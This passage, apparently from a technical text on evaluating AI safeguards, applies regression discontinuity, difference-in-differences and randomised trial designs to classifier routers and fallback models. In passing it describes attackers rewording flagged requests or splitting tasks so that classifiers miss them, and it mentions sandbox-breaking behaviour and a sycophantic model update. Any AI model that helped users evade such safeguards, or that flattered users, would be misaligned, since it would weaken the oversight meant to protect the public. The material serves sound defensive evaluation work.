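None of these tools identifies the missing factor. To find it, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, propose asking the people who choose the treatment. They begin with an example from intensive care, where adjusted estimates from three hospital databases suggest that mechanical ventilation increases deaths among the patients who receive it. They think hidden confounding almost certainly explains this result, since doctors usually ventilate patients for good reason.

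A doctor may struggle to list everything missing from a database, so the researchers would show the doctor pairs of patients. In each pair, both patients look equally ill on the recorded measures, but only one was ventilated. When asked why the treatment differed, the doctor can't cite the recorded severity score and may mention something else, such as laboured breathing. A pair can be even more informative if the ventilated patient looks less ill on the recorded measures.

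In simulations with hidden factors taken from real clinical notes, these pairs were more likely than random pairs to reveal a hidden factor. The researchers then tested the idea on real intensive care records, without asking doctors. They trained a language model to predict ventilation from the recorded measures and the notes. For 2,000 pairs, they removed mentions of one medical concept at a time from the ventilated patient's notes and checked whether the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point.

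The researchers judged 17 of the 20 concepts that turned up most often to be highly plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Yet adding groups of these concepts to the adjustment did not significantly change the estimated effect, and ventilation still appeared to increase deaths. Plečko and colleagues suspect that such conditions appear in the notes of too few of the patients who have them. The method can suggest what to record in future, but it can't fill in missing measurements.

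A developer could use the same approach on a router. Human reviewers can explain why they escalated one account and not a similar one, though, like doctors, they may not know all their reasons. With an automatic classifier, the developer can change the input and run it again. Suppose two users send the same question about scanning a network, and only one gets the fallback. If the developer removes that user's attached file and the score drops below the threshold, the file influenced the routing, and the analyst's data should include its contents. This test is more reliable than asking a language model to explain its verdict, because the explanation may not match the cause.

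The test requires the original inputs and the same version of the classifier, so the developer has to run it before deleting the data. It also detects influences on routing that aren't always confounders. For example, a harmless web page about hacking could trigger the fallback without making the user more likely to cause harm.

The search should be easier than in a hospital, where a doctor might react to anything visible at the bedside. An automatic router can react only to its inputs, which the developer can list. That list won't cover users' decisions, such as turning off automatic switching or rewording a request until it gets through. If those decisions affect both the route and the chance of harm, the developer would have to look for their causes outside the router.

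## Using thresholds and rule changes when routing is fixed

Matching and weighting need similar requests that received different safeguards, and a strict router doesn't produce any. Suppose the router in the invented log gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, then sends every request scoring 0.70 or more to S and the rest to W. The number of requests and the harm rate under each safeguard stay the same.

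Now no request that scores 0.90 goes to W, so an analyst who matches on the score finds no pairs. Weighting also fails because such a request had no chance of going to W, so the weight for estimating its harm rate under W would be one divided by zero. An outcome model could only extrapolate from milder requests. Analysts can still compare the safeguards using requests close to the cut-off or changes to the rule.

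### Comparing requests on either side of a cut-off

A request that scores 0.701 is probably about as dangerous as one that scores 0.699, yet the router gives them different safeguards. A regression discontinuity design uses this fact. If R is the score and c is the cut-off:

> effect at the cut-off = (limit of average Y as R falls towards c) − (limit of average Y as R rises towards c)

The first limit uses only requests under S, and the second uses only requests under W. Their difference is the effect of S if average Y(S) and average Y(W) each change smoothly with the score around c. The analyst doesn't need a full record of severity, because unrecorded severity causes no bias if it also changes smoothly around c. The design fails if something else starts at c, such as a human review of the account.

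A log contains few requests exactly at the cut-off, so the analyst must choose a bandwidth, meaning how far from the cut-off to look. Suppose the harm rate under W in the invented log is 2% at a score of 0.70 and changes by 0.1 percentage points for every 0.01 of score nearby. S halves the rate, so its true effect at the cut-off is −1 percentage point. The log has 200 requests for every 0.01 of score.

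| Scores included (invented log) | Requests on each side | Harm rate under W | Harm rate under S | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 2,000 | 1.50% | 1.25% | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 1,000 | 1.75% | 1.125% | −0.625 | 0.53 |
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 400 | 1.90% | 1.05% | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.69 to 0.71 | 200 | 1.95% | 1.025% | −0.925 | 1.21 |

A wide bandwidth reintroduces a little confounding by severity, while a narrow one leaves too few requests. Analysts therefore usually fit a line to the harm rates on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the lines at that point. In this example, lines fitted to the widest range would give the correct −1 on average, but with a standard error of about 0.74, twice that of the simple averages. A log 100 times as large would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

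The estimate of −1 point applies only to requests that score about 0.70. In the invented log, 18% of these are high-severity, compared with 64% of all the requests that S handles. The average effect across all the requests S handles (the effect on the treated) is −3.24 points, so a developer who used the −1 estimate to decide whether to switch S off would underestimate the increase in harmful exchanges by more than two thirds. The −1 estimate is more useful for deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly. Lowering the cut-off to 0.69 would send about 200 more requests to S and prevent about two harmful exchanges.

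### Bunching and retries

The comparison is unfair if users can influence which side of the cut-off their requests fall on. Users don't normally see their score, but they may find out that the router flagged their request. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that editing a flagged message before retrying often helps. If the most determined attackers reword their requests until the router stops flagging them, W receives additional dangerous requests just below the cut-off, which makes S look better than it is.

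Analysts check for this by looking for a sudden change in the number of requests at the cut-off. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) credits the first such test to McCrary in 2008. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simpler version, in which analysts count the cases in a small window on each side. If an analyst expected about 200 of the 400 requests between 0.69 and 0.71 to fall below 0.70, but 240 did, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one in 10,000 logs.

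If the test shows bunching, the analyst can leave out the requests nearest the cut-off and repeat the test, as *Limitless Regression Discontinuity* (2014) explains, or calculate a range of possible effects. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) does the second, but its method works only if the analyst can reconstruct how the scores would have looked without manipulation.

With a deployment log, the analyst can avoid much of the problem by using only each user's first request on a subject, made before the user knows the router's decision, and treating any retries as part of the outcome. This doesn't catch an attacker who practised on another account. The count of requests near the cut-off may not reveal one either, because the reworded requests could score anywhere below it.

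### Cut-offs that only change the odds

Many routers make exceptions, so a verified user may get W despite a high score, and a user with past violations may get S despite a low one. The analyst can then use a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which divides the jump in the harm rate at the threshold by the jump in the share of requests that get S.

Suppose 10% of requests just below the cut-off get S, compared with 70% just above it, and the harm rate falls from 1.9% to 1.3%. Dividing the change in the harm rate (−0.6 percentage points) by the increase in the share getting S (0.6) gives an effect of −1 percentage point. This effect applies to requests whose safeguard depends on their side of the cut-off, not to requests from verified users who would get W either way. The calculation assumes that crossing the cut-off never makes a request less likely to get S, and that it affects harm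 only through S.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, crossing a cut-off on Anthropic's API can also send later turns of the conversation to the fallback, normally for about an hour. The analyst should therefore count harm over the whole conversation. API customers couldn't do this analysis because they don't receive the risk score.

### Automated moderation on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied the fuzzy design to Facebook's rules against violence and incitement. They note that a randomised experiment would leave some harmful comments in place, and that malicious users could exploit the experiment.

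Facebook's classifier gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. Above one cut-off, Facebook hides the comment unless a reader chooses to show all comments. Above a higher cut-off, it deletes the comment and warns the author. If the author has recently broken the rules, Facebook also blocks them from posting for a day. The paper doesn't report either cut-off. The design is fuzzy because user reports can lead Facebook to remove a low-scoring comment, and other systems can protect a high-scoring one.

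The data cover 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult users in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cut-off. They counted how much the user posted over the next 7 to 28 days and how many of the user's comments Facebook hid or deleted, which they called interventions. They did the same for threads, starting from the first such comment in each thread and following the rest of the discussion. They gave more weight to comments closer to the cut-off and chose the bandwidth that minimised the expected squared error.

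The table shows the main effects of deletion, with the averages just below the cut-off where the paper reports them.

| Group and period | Outcome | Effect of deletion (95% interval) | Average just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Later comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Interventions | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
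| First-time offenders, 7 days | Comments and posts | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | Interventions | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | Comments and posts | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | Not reported |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | Interventions | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | Not reported |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | Interventions | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | Not reported |

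In the first week, deletion roughly halved interventions against first-time offenders. In short threads, it also reduced interventions against other participants, by 0.88 per thread. It had no clear effect in longer threads, but the sample was smaller and the estimates were very imprecise. Hiding a comment had no statistically significant effect on any outcome.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no bunching at either cut-off. Moderation could not have affected comments and interventions that came before the moderated comment, so they also repeated the analysis on those. None of these 48 estimates was significant, which supports the assumption that comments on either side of a cut-off were comparable.

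The researchers conclude that deletion discouraged users from breaking the rules but not from commenting, because the effect on commenting faded while the effect on interventions lasted. The evidence that the effect on commenting faded is weak. At 28 days, the interval for comments and posts includes a loss of 10, which is larger than the loss at seven days. The 28-day analysis also covers only 60,175 first-time offenders, compared with 162,149 at seven days.

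Another weakness of counting interventions is that it misses violations Facebook didn't catch. A user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would seem to have reformed. This resembles the earlier problem of using a safeguard's classifier to evaluate its own decisions.

At the higher cut-off, the study also compares deleting with hiding, because Facebook normally hides comments that score just below it. Deletion might have a larger effect compared with no action, and hiding might work better at a different cut-off. The study measured how moderation changed later behaviour, not how much harm it prevented by keeping a comment from readers. A developer could similarly study whether a fallback changes what users ask next, but would have to measure separately whether the fallback made the flagged exchange safer.

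### Propensities from a fixed algorithm

Some routers combine several inputs and have no single cut-off. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) presents a method for these cases. It requires the analyst to know the algorithm and be able to run it on new inputs.

The analyst first puts the inputs on a common scale. For each request, the analyst then generates many slightly different sets of inputs, runs the algorithm on them and records the share it would send to S. This share estimates what Narita and Yata call the approximate propensity score, which is the limit of the average probability of S within a ball around the request's inputs as the ball's radius shrinks towards zero.

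Suppose a router adds a content score to an account score and uses S if the total is at least 1. A request with scores of 0.55 and 0.47 gets S, but many small variations of it would get W, so its approximate propensity might be 0.6. A request with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would get S in every variation, so its approximate propensity is 1. The analyst drops requests like the second one and compares S with W among the rest, adjusting for their approximate propensities. If people can override the router, the analyst also scales up the result, much as in the fuzzy design.

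With a single score, the calculation is simple. If the ball has radius δ, the approximate propensity within δ of the cut-off is:

> (R − c) ÷ 2δ + ½

With a cut-off of 0.70 and a δ of 0.05, a request scoring 0.72 has an approximate propensity of 0.7, and one scoring 0.68 has one of 0.3. In this case the method is equivalent to a regression discontinuity design that fits lines with the same slope on both sides.

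Narita and Yata tested the method on US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government used a fixed rule based on hospital characteristics to decide which hospitals qualified for certain payments. In a simple regression, each additional $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in a hospital, which would suggest that the money helped hospitals treat more people. When Narita and Yata adjusted for the approximate propensity, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million. They conclude that the funding had little or no effect on hospital activity.

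Their method cannot create overlap far from the boundary. They prove that if the approximate propensity is 0 or 1 across any substantial part of a group of cases, the data cannot determine the average effect for that group. For the request with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the log still contains no information about W.

The method is also harder to apply to text than to images. In one of the paper's examples, a system diagnoses diseases from images, and an analyst can change the brightness of each pixel slightly. There is no equally natural way to make a small change to a sentence, because replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one. For a two-stage router like the one on Opus 5, an analyst might use the scores from both stages as the inputs instead of the text, if the second stage also produces a numerical score.

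### Comparing before and after a rule change

When a developer moves a cut-off, similar requests get different safeguards at different times. If the developer raises the cut-off in the invented log from 0.70 to 0.80, requests with scores between these values move from S to W. The log then contains evidence about that range of scores instead of a single point.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. If attacks became more common and raised the harm rate for all requests by a fifth, for example, the analyst could allow for this by using requests that the rule change didn't affect, such as those scoring 0.60 to 0.70, which went to W throughout.

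| Requests (invented log) | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80, moved from S to W | 1.25% | 3.00% | +1.75 |
| 0.60 to 0.70, W throughout | 1.50% | 1.80% | +0.30 |

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Subtracting the second change from the first gives +1.45 points as the effect of moving requests from S to W. The true effect in the later period is +1.50 points, because S would have had a harm rate of 1.50%. The estimate is slightly too low because subtraction assumes that, without the rule change, both groups' harm rates would have risen by the same number of points, when in fact they would have risen by the same proportion. Dividing the ratios instead (2.4 by 1.2) correctly gives W twice the harm rate of S. An analyst with a real log wouldn't know which assumption was right, but could check which one fitted the months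 before the change.

This design is unreliable if the developer changes several things at once. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes it as cheaper and up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. If the harm rate changed after the release, an analyst couldn't tell whether the new model or the reduced blocking was responsible.

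The rule change can also affect who uses the model. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. If looser rules bring such users back, the requests after the change will come from a different mix of people. Among existing users, researchers might start asking questions they had learned to avoid, and attackers might look for wording that gets past the new classifier. Restricting the study to accounts that were active before the change would exclude new arrivals, but it wouldn't account for changes in what existing users ask.

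### A hypothetical study of one classifier update

Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026 would be a better candidate, because the company changed the classifier separately from the model. Flagged requests went to a fallback (S), and after the update, many requests that would previously have been flagged stayed with Fable 5 (W). A study could estimate how the update affected harm among the requests that changed route.

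The dates of other changes limit the period that the study could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those in June and July.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend access for everyone |
| 1 July | Access returns, with a new cyber classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 July | Last day on which some subscriptions include Fable 5 without usage credits |
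| 6 August | The new biology classifier goes live on Anthropic's own platforms |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 arrives, with changes to prices and safeguards |

This leaves 29 days before the update (8 July to 5 August) and 26 days from the update to the end of August. S may also have changed during the earlier period. Opus 4.8 originally answered flagged biology requests, but Opus 5 had taken over by the time of Anthropic's announcement on 7 August, which doesn't give the date of the switch. If the switch happened between 8 July and 5 August, researchers would need to know which model answered each request.

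The cloud platforms could be a comparison group because they were due to get the new classifier later. But their customers are mostly businesses, and harm among them might follow a different trend. Some might also switch to Anthropic's own platforms to get the update sooner. Biology requests on Opus 5 would be less suitable as a comparison, even though that model has no biology fallback, because people who had used Opus 5 to avoid the fallback on Fable 5 might return to Fable 5 after the update. That would change the mix of requests on both models.

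The study would follow the biology requests that only the old version of the classifier flagged. To find them, the developer would have to run both versions on every biology request from both periods. Comparing the harm rate under S before and after the update would be misleading, because the requests still sent to S would probably be riskier on average. Anthropic's general policy was to delete Fable 5 traffic after 30 days, so the developer would need to start rescoring the July requests almost as soon as the update went live.

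The developer would also need to measure harm the same way throughout. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a possible method, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after answering. This monitoring has run on much of Claude's traffic since June. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

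This measure runs on Fable 5 and later models, so answers from Opus 4.8 may have no assessment. And if each model assesses its own conversations, the update would change the grader as well as the safeguard, because Fable 5 would assess conversations that an Opus model would have assessed before the update. Using a single separate grader for all the exchanges would avoid both problems.

The log for the study would need to include:

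- the time, platform and classifier version for each request
- the scores from both versions of the classifier, and the thresholds in use
- every model that handled the request, including switches carried over from earlier in the conversation
- an anonymous account identifier, so that analysts can link retries and separate new users from existing ones
- the full exchange, or a harm grade from the same grader in both periods

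It would also need many requests. Suppose the harm rate among the affected requests is 0.1% under S and 0.2% under W, the same rates as for ordinary requests in the invented log. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need roughly 40,000 to 55,000 requests in each of four groups: affected and unaffected requests, before and after the update. It would need more if many of them came from the same users.

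The analyst could first check the result by pretending that the update happened on 22 July and repeating the analysis with only data from before the real update. A clear effect on that date would suggest that the two groups were already following different trends. Even if the study passed this check, it would estimate the effect only for requests that the new classifier no longer flagged, most of which Anthropic considers harmless. The most dangerous biology requests went to the fallback both before and after the update, so the study couldn't measure how much harm the fallback prevented for those requests.

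## Assigning safeguards at random

Threshold designs and rule changes compare safeguards only on requests near the boundary between them, while randomised routing can cover any request the developer is willing to include. The developer assigns requests to S or W at random and records the probability used. Hidden severity can't influence the assignment, so the analyst doesn't need a complete record of risk. The hard parts are deciding which requests to randomise, keeping users from moving between the two groups, and collecting enough data.

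### Planning a trial

The developer first chooses two safeguards it would be willing to use on every request in the trial. If W (the usual model) would be unacceptable for some requests, such as detailed questions about making a biological weapon, the developer leaves those requests out of the trial and keeps sending them to S (the fallback). It must decide which requests to leave out using information available before the draw, such as the router's score. The result then applies only to eligible requests.

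For each assignment, the log should store the probability of assigning S, the safeguard drawn, and the safeguard that actually handled the request. The probability matters because developers often start a trial on a small share of traffic and expand it later. If attacks become more common in the meantime, an analyst who pools the two periods without adjusting for the change in probability would compare groups with different shares of requests from each period.

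Before the first random assignment, the developer also writes down the main outcome, the length of follow-up and the grading instructions. A randomised trial needs the same blind grading as any other comparison of safeguards.

The analysis should compare requests or accounts by the safeguard they were assigned, even if they ended up with the other one. Suppose a trial has 1,000 accounts in each group, and 100 in each group belong to determined users. These users have a 20% chance of causing harm under W and a 10% chance under S, and nobody else causes any. Half of the determined users assigned to S then turn off automatic switching and get W instead.

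Fifteen accounts assigned to S cause harm, compared with 20 assigned to W, so offering S prevents a quarter of the harm. If the analyst instead groups accounts by the safeguard they actually used, 5 of the 950 accounts using S cause harm, compared with 30 of the 1,050 using W. S then appears to prevent more than 80% of the harm. This comparison is confounded by severity, even though the safeguards were assigned at random, because more dangerous users tended to avoid S.

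The plan should also specify when the trial can stop early. An analyst who tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below the usual 5% threshold, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good safeguards. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks. The developer can also set a separate limit on serious harm, such as suspending the trial if anyone in it obtains a working attack tool under either safeguard.

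Someone outside the product team should be able to see the results by group and enforce these rules, because the team has commercial reasons to want an annoying fallback to fail, and its safety staff may want their own classifier to succeed. This monitor can also withhold the interim results from both, so that neither changes the grading or the eligibility rules partway through.

### How many requests a trial needs

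The required number depends on the two harm rates. If a trial assigns requests at even odds, the number needed for each safeguard is approximately:

> n = 7.85 × [p(W) × (1 − p(W)) + p(S) × (1 − p(S))] ÷ (p(W) − p(S))²

Here p(W) and p(S) are the harm rates. The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. S halves the harm rate in each row of the table.

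| Harm rate under W | Harm rate under S | Requests per safeguard | Expected harms, W and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (high-severity requests in the invented log) | 5% | About 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1.18% (all requests in the invented log) | 0.59% | About 3,950 | 47 and 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | About 4.7 million | 47 and 24 |

The number of requests needed varies by a factor of about 11,000, but the number of harmful exchanges hardly changes. To detect a halving of harm, a trial must observe about 70 harmful exchanges. Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. If S prevented only 20% of the harm in the invented log, the trial would need about 30,000 requests per safeguard.

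In the second row's trial, W leads to about 23 more harmful exchanges than S would have on the same requests. The developer can lower this number by assigning W to a smaller share of the requests. If W received only 10% of them, there would be about 16 extra harmful exchanges instead of 23, but the trial would need about 27,800 requests in total instead of 7,900.

For rare and serious harms, the developer may have to use a proxy, which is a more common outcome that should rise and fall with the harm. Suppose that 10% of certain cybersecurity requests get working attack code under W and 5% do under S, and that one in 10,000 of the answers containing such code leads to an attack. The attack rates are then 1 and 0.5 per 100,000 requests. A trial that counted attacks would need 4.7 million requests per safeguard and a way to discover the attacks. A trial that counted answers with working code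 would need 430 requests per safeguard.

The smaller trial shows that S halves the number of attacks only if the one-in-10,000 figure is the same for both safeguards. The fallback might mostly fail on code that beginners ask for out of curiosity, while skilled attackers still get what they need by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Working code would then be half as common, but attacks might barely decline. OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update also relied on a poor proxy, because users' approval did not track their welfare.

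### Retries and multiple accounts

If the developer randomly assigns each request to W or S with equal probability, a user who tries three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of meeting W at least once. S would therefore provide little protection against a persistent attacker during the trial.

Drawing a new safeguard at random for each request also measures the wrong effect. It measures how well a safeguard stops a single attempt, but the developer is considering using one safeguard for everyone, and attackers can try again. Suppose S stops each attempt at an attack with a probability of 80%, and W stops none. A comparison of single requests would show that S prevents 80% of harm. But if S were in place for everyone, an attacker who tried three times would get through with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so S would prevent only 51% of these attacks.

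The developer should randomly assign a safeguard to each account at its first eligible request and keep it for the whole trial. An attacker who retries then faces the same safeguard each time, and the analyst can record whether the account ever caused harm.

Assigning whole accounts makes the trial less precise, because requests from one account tend to resemble each other. With m requests per account, the required number of requests grows by a factor of:

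> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within an account are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different accounts, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.05 and every account sends 20 requests, the factor is 1.95, so each safeguard needs about 7,700 requests instead of 3,950, from 385 accounts. If every account sends 200 requests, the factor is about 11, and each safeguard needs about 43,000 requests. The factor is larger when a few accounts send most of the traffic. Harm from deliberate misuse probably comes from a small number of accounts, so ρ could also be much higher than 0.05 for the requests that matter most.

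Some people have several accounts. If someone opens three and the developer assigns each independently, the chance that at least one gets W is again 87.5%. The trial then overstates what S would achieve. Suppose every attacker has two accounts and uses the second only if the first attempt fails. With the figures above, accounts under S cause 80% less harm than accounts under W. But if everyone had S, 36% of attackers would still succeed, so S would prevent only 64% of attacks.

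The developer can reduce this problem by linking accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, and giving every account in a linked group the same safeguard. Attackers who carefully separate their accounts will not be linked. The developer could also vary the share of accounts under S between regions. If harm under W is higher where S is more common, this suggests blocked users are moving to accounts under W.

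On an API, the natural unit of assignment is often the organisation, because its customers share software, prompts and sometimes retry code. The results might then depend on a few very large organisations, even in a trial with thousands. The developer can pair organisations of similar size and subject, then randomly assign one of each pair to S. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each person it serves, the developer could assign people individually, but the business's software might automatically resend a refused request under another identifier.

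Users can also affect each other. Somebody who finds a wording that works under W may post it online, and users under S may try it. No unit of assignment prevents this completely.

### Changing the odds with the risk

A developer can give risky requests a high chance of S and other requests lower chances, then correct for the difference. In another invented trial, the developer can place each request in the right severity band and makes a separate random draw for each one.

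| Severity (invented trial) | Chance of S | Requests under S | Harms under S | Requests under W | Harms under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 9,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 45,000 | 45 | 45,000 | 90 |
| Total | | 54,000 | 495 | 46,000 | 190 |

The raw harm rates are 0.92% under S and 0.41% under W, so S again looks worse, even though every assignment was random. The analyst corrects this by dividing each count of harmful exchanges by the probability that those requests were assigned that safeguard. The true number of harmful exchanges per 100,000 requests is then 450 ÷ 0.9 + 45 ÷ 0.5 = 590 under S and 100 ÷ 0.1 + 90 ÷ 0.5 = 1,180 under W.

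The arithmetic is the same as for propensity weighting in an ordinary log, but the developer set the probabilities and so knows them exactly. Even if the severity bands were poor, the weighted comparison would still be right, because only the recorded band affected the odds of assignment. The comparison can be imprecise, however. If only 1% of high-severity requests went to W, there would be about ten harmful exchanges among them, each with a weight of 100. If none went to W, the trial would contain no evidence about how W handles them.

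### Tie-breaker designs

A tie-breaker design randomises only the uncertain cases. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, analyse it for benefits such as scholarships, where the strongest candidates should clearly get the award. The organiser ranks people by a score, treats everyone above an upper limit and nobody below a lower limit, and draws lots for those in between. Owen and Varian cite a trial of student aid in Nebraska that used this design. They also think it might have suited an old Lanarkshire study of how daily milk affected children's health. Some schools in that study gave the milk to the pupils who seemed to need it most, which may have been the best use of it but badly damaged the comparison.

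When this design is applied to safeguards, the riskiest requests always get S, the safest always get W, and those in between are assigned at random. Suppose the developer replaces the previous section's strict cut-off of 0.70 with random assignment, at even odds, for the 4,000 requests in the invented log that score between 0.60 and 0.80. In this range, the harm rate is 2% under W and 1% under S. The expected difference between the two groups equals the true difference of −1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.38 points. Fitting lines on either side of the strict cut-off gave a standard error of about 0.74 points for the same range, and that estimate was valid only at 0.70.

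The trial causes about five more harmful exchanges than the strict cut-off would, which is a fairly small increase. About 1,000 requests scoring above 0.70 get W instead of S, which adds 12 or 13 harmful exchanges. Another 1,000 scoring below 0.70 get S instead of W, which prevents seven or eight.

Owen and Varian work out this trade-off for a simple model in which half the subjects get the treatment, scores are spread evenly, and the outcome follows one straight line with treatment and another without it. If Δ is the share of subjects assigned by lot, the precision relative to a strict cut-off is:

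> 1 + 3Δ² × (2 − Δ²)

Precision here means one divided by the variance of the estimate. If the treatment helps more at higher scores, the benefit lost by assigning it at random grows with Δ². The table applies both formulas to windows of 20%, 35% and 50%, the sizes that *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) reports from a 1994 comparison.

| Share assigned by lot | Precision relative to a strict cut-off | Precision relative to a full trial | Benefit lost, relative to a full trial |
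|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 25% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 31% | 4% |
| 35% | 1.69 | 42% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.31 | 58% | 25% |
| All | 4.00 | 100% | 100% |

Randomising half the subjects gives 58% of a full trial's precision while giving up a quarter as much immediate benefit. The organiser can use the formulas to calculate the best share to randomise, but only after putting a value on better information for future decisions. Because that value is hard to set, Owen and Varian suggest fixing a minimum precision and choosing the smallest trial that reaches it. Getting half the precision of a full trial requires randomising about 43% of subjects.

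Most routers send far fewer than half of their requests to the stronger safeguard. Owen and Varian consider a similar case in which only 15% of subjects can receive the treatment. Treating the top 10% and choosing at random among the next 10% gave estimates 1.62 times as precise as treating everyone above the 85th percentile.

*A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) extends the design with the rule that a subject with a higher score can never have a lower chance of treatment. A developer would probably want this rule for S, since otherwise a more dangerous request could be less likely to get the stronger safeguard. The best design under the rule needs only three groups, one of which contains a single score. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) covers cases where several features of a subject determine its chance of treatment, and notes that the best probabilities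 aren't always 0%, 50% and 100%.

None of these designs directly measures what W would do to the riskiest requests. In the example, the draw provides no evidence about scores above 0.80, where S probably prevents most of its harm. An analyst can extend the fitted lines into that range, but the estimate then depends on their shape. When Owen and Varian replaced the straight lines with curves, estimates from a strict cut-off became extremely imprecise, especially far from the cut-off. Randomising the middle greatly reduced this imprecision but didn't remove it.

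They mention a variant that gives the top group a small chance of no treatment and the bottom group a small chance of treatment. Every case then has some chance of either treatment or no treatment, so the analyst can weight the results instead of relying on a fitted model. A developer could easily accept sending a few low-risk requests to S, but this variant would also mean deliberately giving W to some of the most dangerous requests.

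### Stripe's randomly approved payments

Stripe, a payments company, has deliberately let through some transactions that it considered dangerous. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat explains that Stripe's model scored each payment for fraud and blocked those above a threshold. Stripe never learned whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. According to the abstract for another Stripe talk, on PyData, a new model trained only on approved payments would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it. This resembles the asthma error in hospital records, where successful treatment hid the danger.

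Stripe solved this by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's made-up example, the model scores a million payments and marks 100,000 for blocking. Stripe lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent. Each represents 20 marked payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, for a total of about 90,000. The model therefore catches about 89% of the fraud, and about 80% of the payments it marks are fraudulent.

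Approving a uniform 5% costs the company too much money on obvious fraud, so Manapat recommends approving more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top of the scale. In one of his examples, a payment scoring 55 has a 30% chance of approval and one scoring 65 has a 20% chance. At a score of 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He compares this to a risk team allowing $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month and wanting to learn as much as possible from it.

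Very low probabilities produce very large weights. Stripe's measurements of its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window fluctuated because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the window. Stripe also had to handle retries, since a fraudster may try the same card ten times. Manapat advises treating the whole payment session as one unit and approving or blocking all its attempts together.

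The same data can test any number of new thresholds or models, as long as the payments they would approve had some chance of approval under the old rules. A developer who randomised safeguards could also use the log to compare several possible routers. However, the talk is about blocking versus approving, and its estimates are little help in judging a third option, such as asking the customer for more proof of identity.

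Stripe could put a price on its mistakes and set a budget for them. A developer can do the same for some harms, such as spam, but not for help with a weapon. It could instead add protection at random, so that nobody would lose a safeguard. In the invented log, the router sends 87,500 requests to W. If 5% of these, or 4,375, got S instead, the developer would expect about nine harmful exchanges among them instead of 19. These counts are small, so the developer would need to combine several such logs. The result would help it decide whether to extend S to more requests, but would not show whether S works on the requests that already get it.

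### Arguments about the ethics

In medicine, the usual justification for assigning treatments at random is equipoise, which means that experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. The same can be true of safeguards, because a fallback may stop some attacks but may also give a security engineer a worse answer and leave a flaw unfixed. For requests in the middle of the risk range, a developer may not know which effect is larger. At the top of the range the developer often does know, and then equipoise can't justify giving anyone W.

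A trial of a new safeguard takes no existing protection away from users or the public, because everyone was under W before it began, but a trial of an existing safeguard removes protection from some of them. *RAW* makes this objection to randomised tests of refusals, which would require a company to answer risky prompts that it would otherwise refuse. It adds that businesses using another company's model through an API can't run such a test because they don't control when the model refuses.

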